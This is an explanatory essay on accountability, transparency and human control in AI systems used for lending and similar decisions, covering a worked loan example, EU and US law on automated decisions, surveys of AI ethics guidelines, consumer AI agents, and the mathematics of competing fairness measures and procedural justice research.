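# Accountability, transparency and human control in deployed AI systems, and their effect on fair outcomes

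## An AI decision and the people around it

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to lend to, hire, insure or investigate. The software typically produces a score, a ranking or a warning, and the organisation acts on it. An AI system is deployed once it is in use and its output affects people.

Three ethical concerns recur in writing about deployed AI systems. Accountability means that someone has to explain and justify the result to people entitled to question it. Transparency means that the people who need information about the system and its decisions can get it. Human control means that people can make the system's behaviour follow their own reasons, including by correcting or stopping it. An organisation could attend to all three and still reject people it should have accepted, so separate evidence is needed to show whether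 any of them makes decisions and errors fall more fairly on different people and groups.

### A loan application, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank scores applicants with software from an outside supplier. The supplier is the developer, the organisation that builds the system, and the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own decisions. A loan officer, the reviewer, looks over some of the results. The applicant is the affected person, because the bank makes a decision about her, though she never uses the software herself.

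The chain begins years before she applies, with records of old loans. Suppose the supplier gathers 200,000 of them. Each record holds what a lender knew about a borrower on the day of the application, such as income, debts and time in the current job, and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. The supplier's engineers can see all of this, and they choose which records and which facts to include. They cannot easily find out whether the people lenders turned away would have repaid, because those people never got a loan. The applicant cannot see the records and probably does not know they exist.

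The engineers train a model on these records. The model is a formula that uses facts about a person to estimate the chance that she will default. Some credit formulas are short enough for anyone to read. SCHUFA, a private German company that sells information on people's creditworthiness, introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. The score runs from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA calculates it from twelve criteria.

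Training usually produces a much longer formula. A program builds it piece by piece, comparing its estimates with what past borrowers did and making whatever change shrinks the errors at each step. The engineers choose the data and the type of formula, but not the numbers in it. Suppose the result is a set of 500 small decision trees, a common design for this sort of data. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is her income above €2,400 a month? does she have more than two credit cards?) that leads to a small amount to be added to or subtracted from the risk estimate. The program adds up the 500 amounts and converts the total into a percentage.

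The engineers can print out every question and recompute the applicant's score exactly, but they may still be unable to explain it. Her two years in her current job might raise the estimate in 140 trees and lower it in 90, by amounts that vary with her rent, her debts and the age of her oldest account. "Too short a time in the job" might then be true only in combination with her rent, or it might be a poor summary of several hundred tiny adjustments. Engineers can estimate how much each fact counted, but the estimate is a simplification made afterwards. Scores from larger models, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, are even harder to explain.

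The model gives this applicant a 12% chance of default. Such scoring assumes that a person will behave much as others with comparable characteristics have behaved, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described in *Case C-634/21* (2023), its ruling on an older SCHUFA score. So the 12% comes from the histories of borrowers who resemble her on paper, and nobody has yet looked into whether she herself is likely to pay.

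The applicant's estimated 12% chance of default leads to a refusal only if the bank sets its cut-off below that figure. Say the bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €9,000 on a default. If *p* is the chance of default, the bank's average result per loan is 1,000 × (1 − *p*) − 9,000 × *p*, which is zero when *p* is 10%. The bank therefore sets its cut-off at 10% and refuses the applicant, although, if the estimate is sound, 88 of every 100 people like her would repay. A bank that earned €1,500 on each repaid loan would break even at about 14% and would lend to the same woman with the same score. The bank's managers can see the cut-off and change it whenever they like. The supplier's engineers have no part in that choice, and the applicant is unlikely to hear of it.

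Cases near the cut-off go to the loan officer. He sees her application, the score and a recommendation to refuse. He can also learn things the model had no access to, such as that her one run of missed payments dates from a hospital stay. He is formally free to override the recommendation, but the bank requires a written justification and a manager's signature each time, and he has forty files to get through that day. He cannot alter the score or the cut-off, and his screen does not show which facts drove the estimate. The concern about human control is that a person who reviews the software's recommendation may be unable in practice to change the result. The German court that sent the SCHUFA case to the CJEU found a similar pattern among real lenders. The CJEU recorded its finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

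### The letter and the complaint

The officer lets the recommendation stand, and the bank writes to the applicant. How much it has to tell her depends on where she lives.

In the United States, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The official comments on the rule suggest choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just qualified. A lender that scores applicants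 with a table of points can find these factors by subtraction, but a model made of 500 interacting decision trees has no points per factor to subtract until someone devises a method for assigning them.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), its guidance on AI in lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote that if a complex algorithm led to a refusal because of the applicant's profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. The duty to give reasons applies, it wrote, even when lenders use "black-box" models that they may not understand well enough to meet it. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, as the accounting firm Forvis Mazars reported in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025), but the duty itself remains. The Bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21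 July 2026, but none of the three changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons in a refusal letter. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still tells lenders to disclose the actual reasons.

Suppose the letter to the invented applicant gives two reasons, "time in current employment" and "existing debt". These may both be accurate, but she still cannot tell whether another six months in her job or paying off €500 would have been enough. European law now goes further than the American rule in addressing this lack of transparency. In 2025 the CJEU ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The phone company had relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference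 agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, she was entitled to an explanation that let her understand which of her data the agency had used and how, and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It might be suitable to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough because, like the printout of 500 trees, it would not give her an explanation she could understand.

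People may not understand their own result even when the formula is short. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected accounts from people whose rating had dropped under the new SCHUFA score although their finances had not changed. One called the drop "neither transparent nor justified". These accounts show that some people are confused, but not how many. Many lenders had not switched to the new, readable score. In *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, SCHUFA said that about 25% of its industry-score customers were using it and that it expected about half to do so by the end of 2026.

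The applicant complains to the bank. The complaints desk replies that the estimate came from the supplier's software and that the bank does not know how the software weighs her data. She writes to the supplier, which answers that it only provides estimates, that the bank set the cut-off and made the decision, and that the formula is a trade secret. Every one of these statements can be true, and she still has no one who will justify the refusal to her. That is the concern about accountability. (Whether anyone in such a chain is morally responsible for a wrong result is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

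In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan, and SCHUFA told her only her score and, in broad terms, how it was calculated. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because, as the CJEU observed, a company that receives a score generally does not have that information. She complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court decided the question of principle in December 2023. It held that calculating a score already counts as an automated decision if a lender gives the score a determining role. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), summarises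 the ruling. A person can therefore ask the scoring company for meaningful information about the logic involved. Where the GDPR allows the decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, they can also obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

The GDPR's restriction covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a bank could argue that it did not apply when a loan officer was involved, because a person had made the decision. The Court made that argument much less useful by treating the score itself as a decision, at least where the officer nearly always follows the score.

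American law divides responsibility for answering a rejected borrower between the lender and the credit reporting agency. According to the Federal Reserve, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell her that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give her the specific reasons for it. The lender must also tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. She therefore goes to the lender for reasons and to the agency about mistakes in her data. This is clearer than letting each company blame the other, but the lender must still explain a score that it may not understand.

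### Software that acts for its user

The bank's software is a decision-support tool. It outputs a number, which affects the applicant only when the bank acts on it. An AI agent carries out tasks, so its output is itself an action, such as sending a message or completing a purchase.

AI agents have recently become ordinary consumer products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched agents called Dots in September 2026. Personal users needed a $100 plan until 2 December, when OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a prompt, depending on which accounts the user has connected. It can keep working after the user closes the app. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, gives the example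 of a Dot assigned to watch an internet bill and look for a better deal whenever the price rises.

With Dots, OpenAI is the developer and also runs the service. The subscriber takes over some of the bank's role in the loan case, since she sets the goal and the limits. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI writes that users define what their Dots may do on their own and can add custom rules, and that a separate check takes place before a Dot acts. Some actions need the user's approval. US subscribers can approve purchases through a payment feature. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought and starts a refund request once she approves. All this is the company's description of its own product, and a list of safeguards doesn't show how often they catch a mistake.

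When the user approves each step, she has one advantage over the loan officer, which is that she knows what she wants. For steps she doesn't approve individually, she decided earlier by writing a rule such as "order groceries under $80 without asking", and that rule will cover purchases she has not thought of yet.

An agent also affects different people. Suppose the loan applicant has an agent look for a cheaper flat, and it emails a landlord the wrong figure for her income. The landlord may not know that software wrote the email, and the applicant may not have read it or be able to say where the figure came from. If the landlord relies on the figure and loses money, he could turn to her or to OpenAI, much as she had turned to the bank and the supplier. The bank's loan officer can put a file aside until the next morning if he distrusts a score, but an agent's email will have gone out by then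 unless the user or the developer arranged in advance for it to wait.

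## How responsible-AI documents frame the three concerns

The loan applicant wanted a person who would justify the refusal, reasons she could act on, and a loan officer who could change the result. Companies, governments and campaign groups have promised people similar things in several hundred statements on ethical or "responsible" AI. These range from short lists of values to long studies, and few are legally binding. Of the 84 AI ethics documents that Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed, 88% had appeared after 2016.

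### What the counts found

Jobin and colleagues labelled the contents of each document with codes such as "disclosure" or "liability" and grouped the codes under eleven principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, and responsibility, which included accountability, in 60. Human control was not a separate principle, and the closest one, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34.

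*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorts the contents of 36 prominent sets of principles into eight themes, one of which is human control of technology. According to the summary in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), every document addressed fairness and non-discrimination. Accountability appeared in 97%, transparency and explainability in 94%, and human control in only 69%.

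Later counts also put transparency near the top. *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, an analysis of 200 guidelines published between 2014 and 2022, found transparency in 82.5% of them and fairness in 75.5%. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted 127 mentions of transparency, 98 of accountability, 86 of fairness, and 64 of human oversight or control in the European Union's ethics guidelines and its AI Act.

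These surveys are less independent of one another than they look, because they draw on some of the same documents. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) found that 20 of the documents in Fjeld's set were also in Jobin's. The collections also lean heavily towards rich countries. South America, Africa and Oceania together supplied less than 4.5% of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues gathered.

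Gornet and colleagues built a much larger collection. They began with 730 documents from earlier studies and public lists, discarded drafts, binding laws and anything unavailable in English, and kept 436. They analysed the vocabulary by computer instead of looking for principles by hand. Words about fairness and bias had a share of 0.48 across the collection, compared with 0.04 for engineers' terms for explaining a model (the abbreviation XAI and the names of two techniques, LIME and SHAP). So charters that call for transparency seldom give a method that the bank's supplier could apply to its 500 trees.

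In the most recent count, *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 instruction files that programmers wrote for coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. It found an ethics-related statement in 39.4% of them. Accountability was the most common principle, appearing in 20.6% of files, followed by transparency and explainability in 16.0%. Fairness was not among the four principles that made up most of the coverage. These results suggest that people can write a good deal about accountability without writing about fairness, though rules for software agents don't necessarily reflect what a bank would promise its customers.

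### One word, several meanings

Two organisations can both promise accountability and mean different things by it. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines "rarely defined" the term. Some assigned responsibility to developers or designers, others to "institutions" or "industry". They also differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is. The bank and the supplier could therefore sign the same charter and still refer the applicant to each other.

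Well-known frameworks divide the three concerns differently. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Virginia Dignum separates accountability, responsibility and transparency. She holds that accountability requires a system to be able to explain and justify its decisions, while responsibility belongs to the people around it. Transparency means that others can inspect and reproduce how the system works, including its use of data. By these definitions, the bank's software could lack accountability even if the bank's staff answered every letter.

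*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) takes four principles from medical ethics and adds a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how the system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). A researcher counting how many documents include each principle must therefore decide whether to count explicability as transparency, accountability or both.

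The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in the same year. The guidelines list transparency and accountability as separate requirements and call human control "human agency and oversight". That phrase covers both the people who supervise a system and the people who use it or are affected by its decisions. A bank could meet the oversight part by appointing a loan officer to supervise its system and still give the applicant no say.

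The figures depend heavily on how requirements such as audits are classified. The EU group lists the ability to audit a system, meaning to examine it in a structured way against a stated standard, under accountability, whereas Corrêa and colleagues put it under transparency. A document that asked only for audits would therefore count towards a different principle under each classification. The percentages are good evidence that certain words are popular, but much weaker evidence that organisations agree on what to do.

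### Good in themselves, or good for fairness

There are two different reasons to want accountability, transparency and human control. The first is that a loan applicant, for example, is entitled to them as a person. If a bank makes a decision that matters to her, it owes her reasons and someone who will answer for it, even if it was right to refuse the loan and the reasons change nothing. The second is practical, because someone who can see how a lender decides may find a mistake or a bias, and someone with the power to correct it may do so.

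Most of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read justify transparency on practical grounds, as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and only a few connect it with participation or democracy. Some also list transparency, audits and rights of appeal among the ways to achieve justice. Jobin and colleagues cite the view that transparency is a "proethical condition", something that helps or hinders the pursuit of ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle itself.

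Different evidence counts against each reason for explaining decisions. If studies showed that lenders who explain their decisions treat people no more fairly than lenders who don't, the practical case for explanation would be much weaker, but the claim that applicants are owed an explanation would still stand because it doesn't depend on better results.

Some documents treat the three concerns as part of fairness. The EU expert group gives fairness a procedural side, which includes being able to contest a decision and obtain redress. It argues that this requires an identifiable accountable party and an explicable decision process. Jobin and colleagues likewise counted "challenge", "remedy" and "redress" under justice and fairness, so some of the 68 documents under that heading may promise an appeal but contain little about who gets refused. There is a reasonable case for calling a decision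 unfair if nobody can contest it. But if a better complaints procedure makes a bank fairer by definition, finding that the bank is fairer doesn't show whether the procedure changed who got loans.

### Business ethics and public policy

Business-ethics researchers tend to treat the concerns as problems a company can manage. Giarmoleo, Ferrero and colleagues (2024), in *What ethics can say on artificial intelligence*, reviewed 309 journal articles published between 1986 and 2021. They identified 21 ethical concerns and divided them into those from the design of AI and those from people's interactions with it. They thought earlier reviews had neglected the proposed solutions and the moral theories behind them, so they mapped both and hoped this would connect academic research with business practice.

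In the loan case, the unreadable formula would be a matter of design, and the officer's deference to the score a matter of interaction. The 10% cut-off does not fit easily under either heading, although it turned the applicant's estimated risk into a refusal. Guidelines have a similar gap, according to *The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (Attard-Frost, De los Ríos and Walters, 2022), a review of 47 of them. Many focus on the fairness, accountability and transparency of algorithmic decisions, while relatively few focus on the ethics of the business decisions that surround an AI system.

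Public-policy writing more often starts with the rights of the person affected and focuses on what governments should require of whoever makes the decision. The remedies differ accordingly. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits for achieving transparency, whereas technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Companies also referred to discrimination significantly less than to fairness or bias. Unlike "bias", which can describe a fault in a dataset that an engineer might repair, "discrimination" means a wrong done to someone and is often illegal.

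Governments are an exception to this contrast, as they mention accountability much less than other kinds of institution do, according to a research summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Documents in both traditions are also mostly addressed to organisations. Of the 84 documents Jobin reviewed, 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff or others in its sphere of activity, and 27 addressed several groups at once. No category was made up of the people whom AI systems help make decisions about, although some of the 27 may have included them. Workers are in a similar position. Most of the 245 guidelines examined in *Governing AI in the World of Work* raised concerns about labour, but only a small minority explicitly mentioned the International Labour Organization or its standards, which already set out employers' obligations to workers.

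### The case against principles

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt makes a well-known criticism of these documents. AI ethics borrowed much of its approach from medicine, where a short list of principles has guided doctors for decades. Mittelstadt argues that the list works in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. They can learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history, and they have established methods for turning principles into clinical decisions. If they fail, a patient can sue them and a professional body can bar them from practising.

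The engineers who build a bank's lending software work for a company that sells to the bank, and the bank's interest in avoiding defaults may conflict with an applicant's interest in getting a loan. No licensing board can stop these engineers from working, and the principle "be fair" does not determine which of two models they should ship. Agreement on principles may therefore hide disagreement about what to build.

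The surveys support part of this. Corrêa and colleagues judged most of the 200 documents they reviewed to be superficial and generic about practical application. They also report that only 9% of the 21 guidelines in an earlier review by Thilo Hagendorff proposed technical ways to carry out the principles. Researchers have since tried to supply the missing detail. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* acknowledges Mittelstadt's criticism and responds by spelling out what each of Jobin's principles asks people to do. This could help engineers who want to follow the principles, but it does not address the lack of sanctions when engineers don't want to or their employers won't let them.

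A harsher charge is ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to look good and avoid regulation. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, wrote in 2019 that technology policy increasingly equated ethics with companies' self-regulation and "shallow appearances of ethical behavior". AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, stopped accepting new guidelines for the inventory in April 2024 because it could no longer maintain it.

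It is hard to establish a motive from a published charter. Jobin and colleagues saw a preference for technical fixes among companies, which is consistent with ethics-washing but also with firms being full of engineers. Bietti herself warned against the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing". If critics dismiss ethics because companies have abused the word, they give up the moral reasoning they need to explain what the companies did wrong.

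Gornet and colleagues report a more practical defence, that charters are a step towards regulation and binding norms. This is consistent with Mittelstadt's argument, since he claimed only that principles were insufficient alone. But binding rules on automated decisions did not require a consensus on AI principles first. The GDPR predates most of the charters, and the woman whom a lender refused in the SCHUFA case won her point under it.

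### From principles to duties

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights. Yuval Shany summarises it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*. Thirteen states sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. The preamble calls for transparency and explainability, accountability, "meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies", and for human dignity and agency to remain central. The operative part calls on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to address the harm AI does to those rights. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. Since Council resolutions do not bind states, this one's immediate effect is to put the charters' vocabulary into an agreed intergovernmental text.

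The EU has gone further by attaching legal duties, including human oversight, to AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. These generally include software that assesses people's creditworthiness or selects job candidates. The duties for such uses were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

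New rules on automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

Colorado retreated from the AI Act it passed in 2024 to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act never took effect and that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as moving the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. Yet the main duties in Zweifel-Keegan's account are about information. Deployers must tell people that they use an AI system, explain its role after an unfavourable decision, and tell those who ask how to correct wrong data. A lender could do all of this and still refuse one group far more often than another,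 although other anti-discrimination laws might apply.

The details were still in dispute in late October. Colorado's attorney general had published draft rules and said that enforcement would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The US Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement is not binding. In its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules. Enforcement is also in some doubt. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier Act. But Zweifel-Keegan, writing on 20 November, still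 treats 1 January as the deadline.

The two states also differ on how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rules. Suppose the invented bank operated in both and neither law exempted it. Colorado's law would cover the bank's software if the score had more than a trivial influence on the refusal, whether or not a loan officer had looked at the file. The applicant could have a wrong income figure corrected, but not the 12% estimate, because the law excludes predictions and scores from correction.

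California's rules apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not apply to the bank if its loan officer knew how to interpret the score, reviewed it along with other relevant information, and had the authority to change the decision. The bank would presumably argue that he meets all three conditions, despite the limits on his time, information and authority. If he does not, the bank must generally offer the applicant either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to a person who can overturn it.

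## What a fair outcome is, and why the three concerns might affect it

A person who reviews a rejected applicant's appeal could make the bank's lending fairer or less fair, and one case isn't enough to tell which. The loan applicant with the 12% risk estimate might well have repaid, but any lender will refuse some people who would have repaid, because no lender can predict perfectly. Outcome fairness concerns how such decisions and errors are distributed across people and groups, so measuring it requires counting them across many cases.

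### Four measures for one lender

Suppose another lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan. The lender approves 540 of them, plus 60 applicants who would default. In group B, 400 would repay. The lender approves 300 of them, plus 60 who would default. Four rates describe the result.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
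|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the lender approves | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 360 of 1,000 = 36% |
| True positive rate | Share of those who would repay whom it approves | 540 of 600 = 90% | 300 of 400 = 75% |
| False positive rate | Share of those who would default whom it approves | 60 of 400 = 15% | 60 of 600 = 10% |
| Precision | Share of approved applicants who repay | 540 of 600 = 90% | 300 of 360 = 83% |

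An advocate for group B might first point out that B's selection rate is only 60% of A's. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. Fairness researchers now use it well beyond employment, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The lender could reply that fewer people in group B would repay. But that would not explain the gap in true positive rates, which cover only applicants who would repay. The lender turns away one in ten of these applicants from group A and one in four from group B.

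The false positive rate is harder to interpret. A bad loan costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt she can't pay, so it isn't obvious that group A gains from its higher rate. Precision is lower in group B, where about 17% of approved borrowers default, against 10% in group A. A manager who looked only at approved loans might therefore think the lender was being generous to group B.

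Real lenders are often in that manager's position. They know whom they approved and who repaid, which gives them the selection rate and precision. They don't know how many good borrowers they refused (60 from group A and 100 from group B in the example), so they have to estimate the true and false positive rates. Adjusting the data can also mislead. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data until both groups had the same share of positive outcomes. The groups then looked equal on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a gap of about 10%.

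Equal rates are not always an improvement, either. The lender could lower group A's true positive rate to 75% by refusing another 90 of the group's creditworthy applicants. This would close the gap without helping anyone in group B. It therefore makes sense to look at the number of mistakes in each group as well as the difference in rates.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, often called its base rate. Out of 1,000 applicants, the lender approves 1,000 × *p* × TPR people who would repay, where TPR is the true positive rate. It also approves 1,000 × (1 − *p*) × FPR people who would default, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of bad loans to good ones is therefore (1 − *p*) × FPR divided by *p* × TPR. The same ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV, where PPV stands for positive predictive value, another name for precision. Setting the two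 expressions equal and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016):

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9, or 15%. For group B it is 2/3 × 1/5 × 0.75, or 10%.

Suppose the lender improves its decisions about group B until both the true positive rate and precision are 90%, as in group A. The last two terms of the identity are now the same for both groups, but *p*/(1 − *p*) is still 1.5 for A and 2/3 for B, so group B's false positive rate must be 6.7%, compared with 15% for group A. If the lender instead gives group B the same true and false positive rates as A, it approves 360 good borrowers and 90 bad ones, and precision falls to 80%. All three measures can match only if the groups repay at the same rate or the lender predicts perfectly.

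Requiring equal selection rates adds a further conflict. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Approving 60% of both would mean lending to at least 200 people in group B who would default. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 33% and 10%. Selecting 30% of each group, with a true positive rate of 70% in both, produces false positive rates of 10% and about 26%.

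Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both claims were broadly right. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the false positive rates were 45% and 23% respectively. By the identity, these figures imply a precision of about 62% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A high-risk label was therefore about equally likely to be correct for both groups, even though the false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants.

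In the COMPAS case, a "positive" is a high-risk label, so a false positive harms the defendant. Chouldechova showed that if the label brings a harsher penalty, the gap in false positive rates leads to a gap in punishment. For instance, if the label added ten months in custody, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average 2.2 months more than white defendants who would not have.

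*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result by considering three requirements for a score: that it has the same distribution in both groups, that it produces equal error rates at every cut-off, and that any given score means the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one can meet any two of these. The paper also proves that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria can't establish that a model is fair, because the model will fail some further criterion whenever the groups' data differ. However, its definition of a criterion is broad enough to include differences that few people would call unfair. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a fairness certificate, but it doesn't show that every lender is treating someone badly. The paper also finds that a score can come close to fairness while remaining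 useful, though the compromise this requires grows with the difference in base rates.

A lender can equalise error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two equal groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the cut-off for the second group raises that group's false positive rate to 26.9%, matching the first group's. But two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group.

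It may also be possible to change the base rates, since someone's chance of repaying is not fixed and may depend on what she gains by repaying. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that an institution can in theory achieve both equal error rates and equal precision if people respond to incentives. It first equalises the error rates and then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. A lender might, for example, offer group B a larger discount for repaying on time. The same approval would then have different consequences for members of the two groups, which could be unfair in another way. Penn and Patty find many circumstances in which this conflict does not arise, but it can't always be avoided.

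Since the measures conflict, someone has to choose between them, and they can't do so by arithmetic. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests starting with how a mistake affects people. If a positive result only triggers a second look, missed cases may matter most, so the aim would be equal false negative rates. If it leads to detention, false positives matter more, because each one means detaining someone who would not have offended. In lending, there is a good case for starting with the true positive rate, because it measures how often people who would have repaid get the loan.

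That choice still takes the 600 and the 400 as given. If fewer people in group B can repay because employers have underpaid them for years, equal true positive rates would leave the effects of that injustice in place. Someone who thinks lenders should help to undo it will care more about selection rates. A lender might answer that loans people can't repay are a poor remedy for low pay, since they leave people in debt. They disagree about what duties lenders have, and better data would not settle that.

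### Fair procedures and feelings of fairness

The applicant could also complain about how the bank reached its decision, whatever she thinks of the result. This is a question of procedural fairness, which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied in the 1970s through simulated legal disputes. They distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence, from control over the verdict. According to Bobocel and Gosse's *Procedural Justice*, one of Thibaut and Walker's main findings was that people preferred procedures that let them present their case, even when someone else decided it.

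In 1980 another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed six rules by which people might judge whether a procedure is fair. It should be consistent across people and over time, suppress self-interest and prejudice, and use accurate information. It should also allow people to correct wrong decisions, reflect the concerns of everyone affected, and conform to accepted moral standards. The bank in the loan case might do well on consistency by using the same 10% cut-off for everyone. It does badly on accuracy if nobody learns that the applicant missed payments because she was in hospital, and on correctability if the loan officer rarely has time to override a refusal.

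Leventhal's rules were mostly speculation at first, but Bobocel and Gosse write that later studies supported them. In *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler tested both sets of ideas using 1984 interviews with 652 people in Chicago about their recent dealings with the police or courts. Whether people thought the authorities had acted fairly depended on more than whether they had won. Seven things contributed separately, including honesty, the quality of decisions and opportunities to correct errors.

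A fair procedure need not produce a fair outcome. The lender with groups A and B could apply one cut-off to everyone, hear every appeal patiently and still approve 90% of creditworthy people in one group and 75% in the other. Thibaut and Walker considered fair procedures and fair outcomes objectively independent, since a court can convict a guilty person after a badly run trial.

Perceived fairness, meaning how fair people judge a decision or procedure to be, is a third kind of fairness and can differ from the other two. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that people may not see a process as fair even when it meets some objective standard.

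Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, studied how the ability to understand and change an algorithm's decision affects its perceived fairness. They asked 71 people, in 23 small groups, to divide snacks and drinks that they could take home. Each person entered how much they wanted each item, and an algorithm proposed an allocation. Participants rated its fairness after seeing the result, again after seeing an explanation and everyone's preferences, and again after a chance to change the allocation and discuss it.

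The explanation made some people think better of the result, because they learned that the rest of their group had wanted different things, but it made others think worse of it, because they saw how unevenly the benefits were distributed. It also made some people hold the algorithm less accountable, and twelve participants concluded that any bad result was the fault of the people who had entered the preferences. Being able to change the allocation had a much more consistent effect. Every group considered it fair afterwards, even though only 22% of the groups had changed it and everyone in the other groups received the same as before.

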